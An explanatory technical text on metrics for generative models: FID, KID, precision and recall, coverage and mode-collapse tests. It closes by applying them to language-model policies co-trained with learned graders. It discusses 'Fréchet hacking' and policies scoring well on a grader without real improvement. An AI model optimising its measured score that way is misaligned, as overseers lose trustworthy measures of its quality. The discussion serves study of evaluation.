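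This formula doesn't use real images, so a generator that produces a single image for each class can get a perfect score, as Lucic and colleagues pointed out. The score can also favour bad images when the data don't resemble ImageNet. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (*Demystifying MMD GANs*, 2018) trained eight GANs on bedroom photographs and also scored real ones. The real photographs got 2.36, lower than any of the GANs. The GAN with the highest score, 3.46, had the second-worst Fréchet Inception Distance of the eight.

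### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to bring the real images back into the score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass every training image through Inception and keep the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer outputs, called features, instead of the class probabilities.
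2. Compute the mean of these feature vectors, $\mu_r$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma_r$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
3. Generate 50,000 images and compute $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ in the same way.
4. Treat both sets of features as Gaussian and compute the distance between the two Gaussians,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

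Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one Gaussian into the other.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real feature follows $N(0, 1)$ and the generated one follows $N(0, 0.25)$, both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the FID is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. As a check, halving every value turns the first distribution into the second, and the average squared change is also $\mathbb{E}[(x/2)^2] = 0.25$.

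With several features, FID also depends on the covariances. Suppose two real features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and a generator matches both means and both variances but makes the features independent. The FID is then $4 - 2(\sqrt{1.8} + \sqrt{0.2}) = 0.42$. A generator that draws plausible wheels and plausible roads, but not together, would get a worse FID for the same reason.

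FID depends only on the means and covariances of the features, so other differences between the distributions have no effect on it. Suppose the real feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the generated feature follows $N(0,1)$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is 0. But the generator produces exactly −1 or +1 with probability 0, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$, its maximum. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a distance between feature distributions.

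### The original tests

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They computed the reference statistics from all the images and then damaged 50,000 of them in six ways, each at increasing strength. They added Gaussian noise, blurred the images, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into a swirl, turned random pixels black or white, and replaced some of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with the strength of the damage in all six cases, while a distance based on the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or fell.

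When Bińkowski and colleagues ran a similar test, the Inception Score tracked the damage more consistently than Heusel and colleagues had found, and they suspected that such results depend on small details of the evaluation. Heusel and colleagues described their result as agreement with human judgment, but they ranked the images by the strength of the damage, not by people's ratings. A swirled photograph is also unlike a typical generator's mistake, such as a sharp face with mismatched eyes.

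Heusel and colleagues also used FID as a training curve. Their paper was mainly about giving the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. It includes a proof that such training converges to a local equilibrium, but the proof assumes smooth gradients, which networks with rectifiers do not have. To track sample quality, they computed FID every 1,000 updates of a convolutional GAN and repeated each setting eight times. On CelebA and on bedroom photographs, every run with a single learning rate eventually diverged, and the FID curves showed when. The best FID on CelebA was 12.5 with separate rates and 21.4 with a single one. Both figures are probably slightly optimistic, because they had used FID to choose the learning rates and the stopping points.

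### Comparing seven losses

A score computed separately from the GAN's own losses also allows comparisons between GANs trained with different losses, whose loss curves differ in scale and ideal value. Lucic and colleagues compared seven GANs and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that trains without a discriminator. They tested minimax, non-saturating and Wasserstein GANs, as well as LSGAN, which uses a squared-error loss; DRAGAN, which penalises the discriminator's slope near real data; and BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder.

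All seven GANs used essentially the same architecture. For each GAN and dataset, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random settings of learning rate and other training choices. They computed FID every five epochs, using 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, and kept the lowest value from each run. They then retrained with the best setting 50 times, using different random seeds. The whole study took about 6.85 GPU-years. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FID across these seeds, excluding outliers.

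| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN (clamped weights) | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
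| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014 and that extra tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. A "bad" GAN with a large tuning budget could outperform a "good" one with a small budget. At small budgets, they could not make any statistically significant comparison. They therefore recommended reporting the distribution of results at a fixed budget instead of the single best score.

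The losses differ more in the table than that conclusion suggests. WGAN-GP has by far the best FID on CelebA and the worst of the GANs on MNIST, and these differences are much larger than the spread over seeds. The clamped WGAN has a lower mean FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on MNIST. Its weakness appeared in a smaller search, where Lucic and colleagues tried 50 settings from ranges they had chosen on Fashion-MNIST. Those ranges worked well on the other datasets for the non-saturating GAN but less reliably for the WGAN. The study covers only small images and one modest architecture, and Lucic and colleagues expected that larger networks might widen the differences between losses.

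They also tested whether FID detects missing kinds of image. They split a ten-class dataset in half, kept only the first few classes in one half, and computed the FID between the two halves. FID rose sharply as they removed more classes.

### Bias from finite samples

FID can never be negative, so chance differences between two sets of images can't cancel out. Bińkowski and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, whose training and test images should come from the same distribution and have a true FID of about 0. With 10,000 images, their estimate was about 8.1. Lucic and colleagues got 5.19 for nearly the same comparison, so FIDs from different papers may not be comparable.

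A simplified case shows why the bias is large. Suppose there are $d$ independent features with variance 1, the real statistics are known exactly, and the generator is perfect. With $n$ generated images, errors in the estimated mean add about $d/n$ to the FID, and errors in the estimated covariance add about $d^2/4n$. The bias is negligible for one feature, but the covariance part grows with the square of the number of features, and Inception has 2,048. Inception's features don't all vary this much, so the formula shows how the bias grows but not its actual size.

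The bias would matter less if it were the same for every generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, argued that it is not. With $N$ generated images, the expected estimate is

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

and $K$ depends on the generator. Plotting FID against $1/N$ gave nearly straight lines with very different slopes. In one case they trained two GANs with identical architectures, and which one had the lower FID depended on $N$. The following invented example has the same pattern, with $K = 100{,}000$ for generator A and $K = 40{,}000$ for generator B.

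| Generated images | FID of A | FID of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 50,000 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 100,000 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Generator A is better, but anyone using the usual 50,000 images would choose B. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, because FID varies little between samples of the same size. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 features in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order. They warned that the small variance could convince people that their estimate was the true value.

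To correct for FID's bias, Chong and Forsyth computed it at several sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000, fit a straight line against $1/N$ and took the line's value at $1/N = 0$. They could not check that value directly, but the same method accurately predicted the FID at 100,000 images from 50,000. They advised against ever comparing generators by FID at a fixed sample size, whereas Lucic and colleagues had considered such comparisons sound when the samples are large. The dispute hardly matters for a difference like that between 12.5 and 21.4, but it does for two good generators whose scores differ by a few tenths. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (October 2026) still describes the bias as large enough to affect comparisons at practical sample sizes.

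### The influence of ImageNet

Inception learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes, so it may lack features that don't help with that task. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) added one image to a set of 49,999 generated images and measured how strongly FID responded to each part of it. On a dataset of faces, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception responds to whatever else it recognises, such as seat belts and bow ties. On cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the sensitive areas matched the subject better.

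Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered the FID without changing any image. They sorted 50,000 real faces by the ImageNet class to which Inception gave the highest probability, and selected generated faces so that each class had as many generated images as real ones. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70 (11.3%), and on four other datasets it fell by 8.4% to 10.7%. With features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the distance on faces fell by 8.5%. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 0.7%. If the faces had improved, the CLIP distance should also have fallen clearly. FID fell much further when they selected images from a pool of 250,000 candidates to minimise it directly.

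The ResNet-50 result also weakens earlier evidence that FID rankings depend little on the network used to compute them. Lucic and colleagues recomputed FID on CelebA with VGG and found a rank correlation of 0.9 with the usual version. But VGG was also trained on ImageNet, so the two networks could agree because they share the same bias.

The same weakness affects ordinary GAN training when the discriminator starts from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined FastGAN with such a discriminator. Its FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but human raters judged its images to be worse. The researchers attributed part of FastGAN's FID to ImageNet features that had leaked into the generator through the discriminator. The generator was not trained on FID, but its discriminator was pretrained on the same dataset as the network that FID uses to compare images.

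Several early studies found that FID correlated reasonably well with human ratings, and later ones found discrepancies mostly on images unlike ImageNet's. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models now have a lower FID than real validation images, although people can still tell their outputs from real ones. Once a model's FID is below that of real validation images, a further drop is weak evidence that its images look better.

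### Replacements and current practice

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID), which uses the same Inception features without assuming that they are Gaussian. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors with the function $k(x, y) = (x\cdot y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $x, x'$ drawn from the real images and $y, y'$ from the generated ones,

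$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If the two distributions match, a real image is on average as similar to generated images as to other real ones, and KID is zero. Leaving out each image's comparison with itself makes the estimate unbiased at any sample size. Between CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was already close to 0 with 2,000 images, while FID was still large.

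The cubic kernel also makes KID sensitive to skewness. Let a real feature be −2 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.8, and let the generated feature follow $N(0,1)$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is 0. The average cube is −1.5 for the real feature and 0 for the generated one, so KID is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. In the earlier example with −1 and +1, the average cubes are also equal, so KID is 0. A different kernel could tell those two distributions apart.

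KID and FID ranked the eight GANs trained on bedrooms in exactly the same order. According to Chong and Forsyth, few researchers had adopted KID, probably because its estimates vary more between samples than FID's. KID also inherits every limitation of the Inception features.

Other proposals change the network, computing the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP or from DINO, which learns from images without labels. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) objects that these networks, like Inception, average their features over the whole image and learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. *Representation Fréchet Loss* proposes averaging a normalised distance over six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. Generators that score better than real validation images on FID alone still score substantially worse than them on this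 average. The average still depends on the choice of networks and compares only means and covariances. The *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* uses wavelet coefficients instead of a trained network, but *APEX* (2026) criticises it for keeping the Gaussian assumption.

None of these has displaced FID. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement, calls it the "de facto standard metric" and notes that FID's covariance estimate breaks down numerically unless there are more images than features (2,048). *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (October 2026) collects criticisms of FID. Inception features fail statistical tests of whether they are Gaussian, changing how images are resized shifts FID by several points on identical data, and automatic scores often disagree with human judgments. The paper criticises replacing one number with another, and instead splits the Fréchet distance into shares for different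 directions in feature space, which shows where the generated images differ from real ones.

Careful researchers report FID alongside other measures. For example, *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) reports FID, KID, and separate scores for image quality and coverage. It compares 10,000 generated images per random seed with the same 10,000 training images for every model. Repeating the comparison with held-out test images changed the values by a few tenths at most and did not change the ranking of the models.

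### Why a fixed judge works, and when it stops

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the Inception network and the real images' statistics stay fixed throughout training. If the sample size and image processing also stay the same, a fall in FID from 60 to 20 means the generated features have moved closer to the real ones in mean and covariance. Small drops are less certain evidence of improvement, because FID's bias can change as the generator does.

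This makes it possible to use ordinary validation methods on a GAN. Bińkowski and colleagues used KID to set the learning rate automatically. Every 2,000 generator updates, a statistical test compared the current samples with those from 20,000 updates earlier. After three tests in a row without a significant improvement, the procedure halved the learning rate.

Using a fixed reference set for FID doesn't prevent copying. Lucic and colleagues pointed out that a "memory GAN", which stores the training images and reproduces them, would get a near-perfect score. Comparing the samples with held-out images does not solve this, because the copied images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

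FID also stops being an independent measure if the generator trains on it. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) added FID to the loss of a spectrally normalised GAN, and its FID fell from 22 to 11. Some images did get better, but the paper raises the question of whether optimising FID improves images in general. *AdvFD* (2026) covers diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When these models train to reduce Fréchet distances computed with fixed networks, those distances improve much faster than distances computed with networks held out of training, which the paper calls "Fréchet hacking". Its remedy is to add a component that keeps changing with the generator, as a GAN's discriminator does. This gives the generator a harder target, but progress on a changing target again has no fixed meaning, so measuring it requires networks that were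 not used in training.

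## Counting how much of the data the generator covers

FID combines image quality and variety in one number, so generators with opposite faults can get similar scores. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on MNIST, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced convincing images of only some digits, while the other produced poor images of all ten. Producing only some of the kinds of example in the data is called mode collapse, and neither the generator's loss nor the discriminator's reliably reveals it.

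### How collapse hides from both losses

Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its samples at the single point the discriminator scores highest. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards that point. The discriminator then lowers its score there, another point becomes the highest, and the generator moves towards that one.

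The four equally common modes used earlier show how the losses change during such a cycle. Suppose the generator produces only mode A, and the discriminator outputs 0.2 on A and 0.8 on the other three. The discriminator's loss is 0.79 and the generator's non-saturating loss is 1.61. When the generator jumps to mode B, the discriminator's loss rises to 2.18 and the generator's falls to 0.22. Once the discriminator has learned to output 0.2 on B and 0.8 elsewhere, both losses return to their old values. The losses rise and fall as if the two networks were competing well, but the generator never covers more than a quarter of the data at once.

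Metz and colleagues saw this *rotating collapse* when they trained a small GAN on eight Gaussians arranged in a ring. The generator kept moving from mode to mode, and at any moment it gave significant probability to only one. In *stable collapse*, the generator stays on the same few modes. The MNIST generator stuck on one digit class is an example, and its duality gap was flat but above zero.

A generator can also cover every mode but produce too little variety within each. To test for this, Metz and colleagues gave each MNIST digit a random colour drawn from a normal distribution, then compared the colours of generated digits with those in the data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two was 0.034 for their largest ordinary GAN and 0.025 for an improved version. The lack of variety was almost invisible in the samples.

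Mode collapse can make samples look better, because the generator uses all its capacity on the most typical examples. People also can't tell which of 1,000 kinds of image are missing by looking at a sheet of 64 samples.

Training the discriminator for longer may not expose the collapse either. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) draws on an earlier theoretical result that, with a discriminator of size $n$, the training objective can be within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum while the generator produces only about $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ different images. These need not be copies of training images, so checking for memorisation may not find the collapse.

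Authors define "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" differently. *CADMA* (2026), for example, uses "mode dropping" only for regions of the data with too few generated samples and "mode collapse" only for regions with too many. Here, "mode collapse" covers both.

### Counting modes that are known in advance

The simplest measure is the number of modes the generator covers, which requires data whose modes are known. For Gaussian mixtures, *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) treats a mode as covered if at least 1% of its fair share of the samples fall within three standard deviations of its centre. With 2,500 samples on a grid of 25 Gaussians, each mode's fair share is 100, so one sample is enough to count a mode as covered.

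An engineer cannot tell rotating collapse from stable collapse by counting modes at a single checkpoint, because both generators on the ring cover one mode out of eight. The engineer would have to record which mode the generator covers at each of several checkpoints. Pooling the samples from those checkpoints would be a mistake, because a rotating generator could then appear to cover all eight.

Modes can also be counted on images using Stacked MNIST, as Huang and colleagues did. The dataset's 1,000 classes are the combinations of three digits, one in each colour channel, and the digit classifier labels each channel separately. Metz and colleagues drew 25,600 samples from each generator and counted a class as found if at least one sample belonged to it. They used this test to evaluate *unrolling*, their remedy for collapse. Before each generator update, unrolling simulates several further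 discriminator updates and differentiates through them, so the generator's gradient accounts for how the discriminator would change in response. On the ring, ten simulated steps were enough for the generator to spread over the whole distribution.

They also reported the KL divergence between the generator's class frequencies and equal frequencies. This divergence would be $\ln(1000/m)$ if the generator produced $m$ classes equally often and no others. Beside the count, the table therefore gives the number of equally common classes that each reported divergence corresponds to, $1000\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$.

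| Unrolling steps | Classes found, smaller discriminator | Equally common equivalent | Classes found, larger discriminator | Equally common equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 2.5 | 628.0 | 76 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 2.7 | 523.6 | 87 |
| 5 | 236.4 | 9.4 | 732.0 | 190 |
| 10 | 327.2 | 9.5 | 817.4 | 239 |

The smaller discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size and the larger one was half. Unrolling helped in both cases, but the class counts greatly overstate how varied the generators were. The generator that produced 327 classes had class frequencies as uneven as those of a generator making fewer than ten. The counts are misleading because a class generated at a hundredth of the proper rate still has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 25,600 samples.

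Class counts from different papers are hardly comparable. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 classes without unrolling, so they shrank the networks to make the test harder. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports 99 classes for a standard convolutional GAN and 48.7 for an unrolled one, while *PacGAN* (2017) notes that unrolled GANs can recover up to 82% of the classes with ten unrolling steps.

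PacGAN shows the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, which makes groups of near-identical samples easier to identify as generated. *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (2020) reports that PacGAN with groups of four produced all 1,000 classes, with a KL divergence of 0.07. That divergence is equivalent to about 930 equally common classes.

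Mode counting cannot detect modes that nobody has listed. It is also a poor measure of image quality, because the classifier assigns every image to some class, even an unreadable smudge.

Each of CIFAR-10's ten labelled classes contains many unlabelled kinds of image. Metz and colleagues therefore searched for the noise vector with which each generator best reproduced a given training image. They compared an ordinary GAN, which has no unrolling steps, with GANs that had 1, 5 and 10. The samples from all four looked equally good, but the ordinary GAN gave the closest reproduction for only 0.63% of the images, against 61.09% for the GAN with ten steps. The ordinary GAN had probably dropped the kinds of image it could not reproduce.

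### Precision and recall

Measures of precision and recall need real examples but no list of modes. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall where real data lie, and recall is the share of real data that the generator could produce. These definitions leave open how to treat two distributions that occupy the same region in different proportions. Sajjadi and colleagues handled this with a curve. For each positive number $\lambda$, they computed

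$$\text{precision} = \sum_x \min(\lambda p(x),\, q(x)), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_x \min(p(x),\, q(x)/\lambda).$$

In the four-mode example, a generator that produces one mode has a maximum precision of 1 and a maximum recall of 0.25. A generator that puts 85% of its samples on one mode and 5% on each of the others has a maximum precision and recall of 1, because it produces every mode. But at $\lambda = 1$, its precision and recall are only 0.40. Reporting only the two end points of the curve would hide the uneven proportions.

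To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues computed Inception features, sorted the real and generated images together into 20 clusters, and compared the shares in each cluster. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this failed when many generated images were packed closely together. They returned to the simpler definitions and estimated the two regions with nearest neighbours:

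1. Pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through VGG-16, an image classifier, and keep a feature vector for each.
2. Draw a sphere around each real vector that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together, these spheres estimate the region of the real data.
3. Do the same for the generated vectors.
4. Precision is the share of generated vectors inside at least one real sphere, and recall is the share of real vectors inside at least one generated sphere.

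With these measures, they found that BigGAN, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, had a quite good FID on classes such as "Lemon" and "Broccoli" but very low recall, meaning poor coverage. Photographs of lemons vary little, so missing much of that variation changes the mean and covariance of the features only slightly.

The opposite failure occurred in StyleGAN, trained on faces. Two versions had almost the same FID, but one produced good images with less variety, while nearly all of the other's images were of low quality. Which fault FID reflects more strongly also depends on the dataset. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), FID tracked precision more closely than recall on two datasets of faces, and recall more closely than precision on the more varied ImageNet and COCO.

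### Density and coverage

A sphere's radius depends on how far away its neighbours are, so an isolated point gets a very large sphere. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements that use spheres around the real points only. With $n$ real points $x_i$, $m$ generated points $y_j$, and $B_i$ the sphere from $x_i$ to its $k$th-nearest real neighbour,

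$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\#\{i : y_j \in B_i\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : B_i \text{ contains some } y_j\}.$$

Density counts how many of the spheres around real points each generated sample falls into, whereas precision only checks whether it falls into at least one. Coverage is the share of those spheres that contain a generated sample.

A small example on a line, with $k = 2$, shows why the choice of spheres matters. The real points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which form two modes. The generator produces six samples, and five of them are 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, all in the left-hand mode. If the sixth is 7, it matches nothing in the data. If it is 0.9, the generator makes no bad samples but still misses the right-hand mode.

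| Measure | Sixth sample at 7 | Sixth sample at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Density | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bad sample doubles recall because its sphere contains the whole missing mode. Its second-nearest generated neighbour is 5.5 away, so the sphere stretches from 1.5 to 12.5. Coverage stays at 0.50 because the sample, at 7, lies outside every real sphere. Density exceeds 1 in both cases, so the bad sample in the first case would be easy to overlook.

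Naeem and colleagues found the same weakness in recall when they tested it on images from a real generator, StyleGAN. They split the images into inliers and outliers at a ratio of ten to one, then gradually added the outliers back to the inliers. Recall rose by more than 11% on celebrity faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case, in which a "generator" that outputs only the two training images farthest from each other gets a precision of 1 and a recall of about 1. The sphere around each image reaches the other, so it contains the entire training set.

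Recall also does not reveal gradual collapse. Naeem and colleagues started with a perfect copy of a ten-mode mixture and moved probability from nine modes to the tenth. Recall did not fall until the tenth mode held about 90% of the samples. The few samples left in the other modes were far apart, so their spheres grew and still covered those modes. Coverage fell gradually throughout, and the same happened with MNIST digits.

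Still, coverage is not very sensitive to wrong proportions. Naeem and colleagues proved that if both sets come from the same distribution, its expected value is close to $1 - (n/(n+m))^k$, whatever the distribution or dimension. For $k = 5$ and equal sample sizes, this is 0.969. When modes are well separated, the formula also applies within each mode. If a mode receives half its proper share of samples, its coverage drops only from 0.97 to 0.87, and with a fifth of its share, its coverage is still 0.60. A generator that produces half the modes 50% too often and the other half 50% too rarely would have an overall coverage of about 0.93, close to the 0.97 expected from a perfect generator.

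All these measures also depend on the feature space. Naeem and colleagues scored a generator of spoken digits, using sound spectrograms as images. Coverage was 0.020 with VGG-16 features learned from ImageNet and 0.653 with a randomly initialised VGG-16 reduced to 64 features. They considered the higher score more sensible because the samples did cover the different digits. In this test, changing the network affected coverage far more than changing the generator plausibly would.

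### Revisions since 2025

In *Position* (2025), Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar tested the existing measures of fidelity and diversity with simple checks whose pass criteria they had fixed in advance. They concluded that all current measures are flawed, because every one failed many of the checks.

*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that nearest-neighbour precision and recall, coverage and some later variants all estimate the end points of precision-recall curves. This helps explain why these metrics react weakly to wrong proportions, since the 85% generator above had perfect end points despite its wrong proportions.

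*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces two metrics that limit how much each point can contribute. *Clipped Density* caps each generated sample's score at 1, so good samples cannot make up for bad ones. It also caps the size of the sphere around each real point at the median. *Clipped Coverage* counts the generated samples in each of these spheres and gives full credit only when there are at least $k$. With $k = 5$, halving a mode's proper share of the generated samples lowers its expected score before calibration from 0.75 to 0.47, a much larger drop than in ordinary coverage.

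Salvy and colleagues then calibrated both scores so that replacing a share $x$ of good samples with bad ones should lower each score to $1 - x$. They tested this by mixing noise images into CIFAR-10, and Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure that fell linearly.

The best generators scored about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of faces, which Salvy and colleagues interpreted as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. They also noticed that the best scores rose with the size of the training set, to about 0.7 on 1.5 million bedroom images and 1.0 on ImageNet. We can't tell from the scores alone whether models learn better from more data or the scale means different things on different datasets.

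Subsampling can also mislead because removing samples enlarges the spheres around those that remain. Measures that use these spheres, such as recall, can then move in the wrong direction, so comparing recall between generators requires the same number of samples from each. *M3-Score* (2026) removed generated radiology images in a fixed random order and computed the measures at each stage. Coverage moved in the expected direction with features from all twelve blocks of the encoder network.

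CADMA scores regions with too few samples separately from regions with too many, because two generators with similar recall can differ in which of these problems they have. All of these revisions still depend on a feature network.

### Near-duplicates and the birthday problem

Arora and Zhang's test uses the birthday problem, so it needs neither modes nor a reference set. With 365 possible birthdays, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share one. If a generator produces $N$ equally likely images, the probability that a batch of $s$ contains no repeat is about $e^{-s^2/2N}$. This probability is one half when $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, so a batch size with a 50% chance of a repeat suggests a support (the number of distinct images) of the order of $s^2$.

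Because a GAN rarely produces exactly the same pixels twice, the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks them for duplicates. The program compared faces by their pixels and CIFAR-10 images by features from a trained classifier. A better program could only find more duplicates, so Arora and Zhang treated their estimates as upper bounds.

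| Generator and data | Batch with about a 50% chance of a near-duplicate | $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN (a mixture of three), faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI (also learns to map images back to noise), faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, CIFAR-10 automobiles and frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 | 250,000 |

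The face dataset has just over 200,000 images, so the DCGAN's support was smaller than its training set. The duplicates clearly differed from their nearest training images, which rules out simple copying. Stacked GAN had the best Inception Score on CIFAR-10 at the time, 8.59, yet a batch of 50 of its automobile images was likely to contain a pair of near-duplicates.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory had suggested it might. They called this a crude first test because they changed only the width of the layers.

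Frequent duplicates do not always mean that the support is small. If one image has a probability of 10% and the rest is spread over a huge number of others, a batch of 20 will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang argued that such an imbalance is also a failure. The test also cannot show which kinds of example are missing, so a generator of a million different faces could pass even if none of them wore glasses. Because the test needs no real data, one could adapt it to check whether a policy's outputs are narrowing.

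The birthday paradox test works poorly when samples are blurry or corrupted. Faces from a variational autoencoder were too blurry for anyone to judge whether two were the same. With a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images that shared a fixed noise pattern. Arora and Zhang counted 43 corrupted images among 900 samples, and the closest pairs of uncorrupted bedrooms did not look alike.

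## How far the lesson carries to a policy trained against a learned grader

A co-training run usually logs the policy's mean reward and the grader's loss, two curves that look like a GAN's. The more closely the set-up matches a GAN, the more of the GAN evidence applies to them.

| In a GAN | In co-training |
|---|---|
| Generator | Policy |
| Discriminator | Grader |
| Mean score the discriminator gives to generated samples | Mean reward |
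| Discriminator loss | Grader loss |

In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, the match can be exact. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that a common version of the problem is a GAN whose discriminator has the form

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

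Here $\tau$ is a sequence of actions, $R$ is its learned reward, $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces it, and the constant $Z$ turns $e^{R}$ into a probability distribution. This is the formula for the best discriminator, $p/(p+q)$, with $e^{R}/Z$ in place of the data density $p$, so training the discriminator means learning the reward.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a close relative of GAN training for language models, in which a policy is co-trained with a grader that learns to tell human-written outputs from the policy's. The reward is the grader's probability that a human wrote the output if the output passes an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, and zero if it fails. Below, *imitation grader* means a grader of this kind, and *correctness grader* means one that learns from labels marking outputs as right or wrong. The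 analogy with a GAN is looser for a correctness grader.

### What carries over

A mean reward depends on both the policy and the current grader. For the imitation grader of Damani and colleagues, let $\rho$ be the distribution of human outputs and $\pi$ that of the policy's passing outputs. The best grader gives an output the score $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, which averages 1/2 over the policy's passing outputs when the distributions match and less otherwise. The mean reward is that average times the pass rate. With this grader, a policy that passes 60% of the time with outputs just like a human's has a mean reward of 0.30. So does a policy that always passes but whose outputs look machine-made and score 0.30 on average. With a poor grader that gives 0.9 to everything, the first policy would have a mean reward of 0.54 and the second 0.90.

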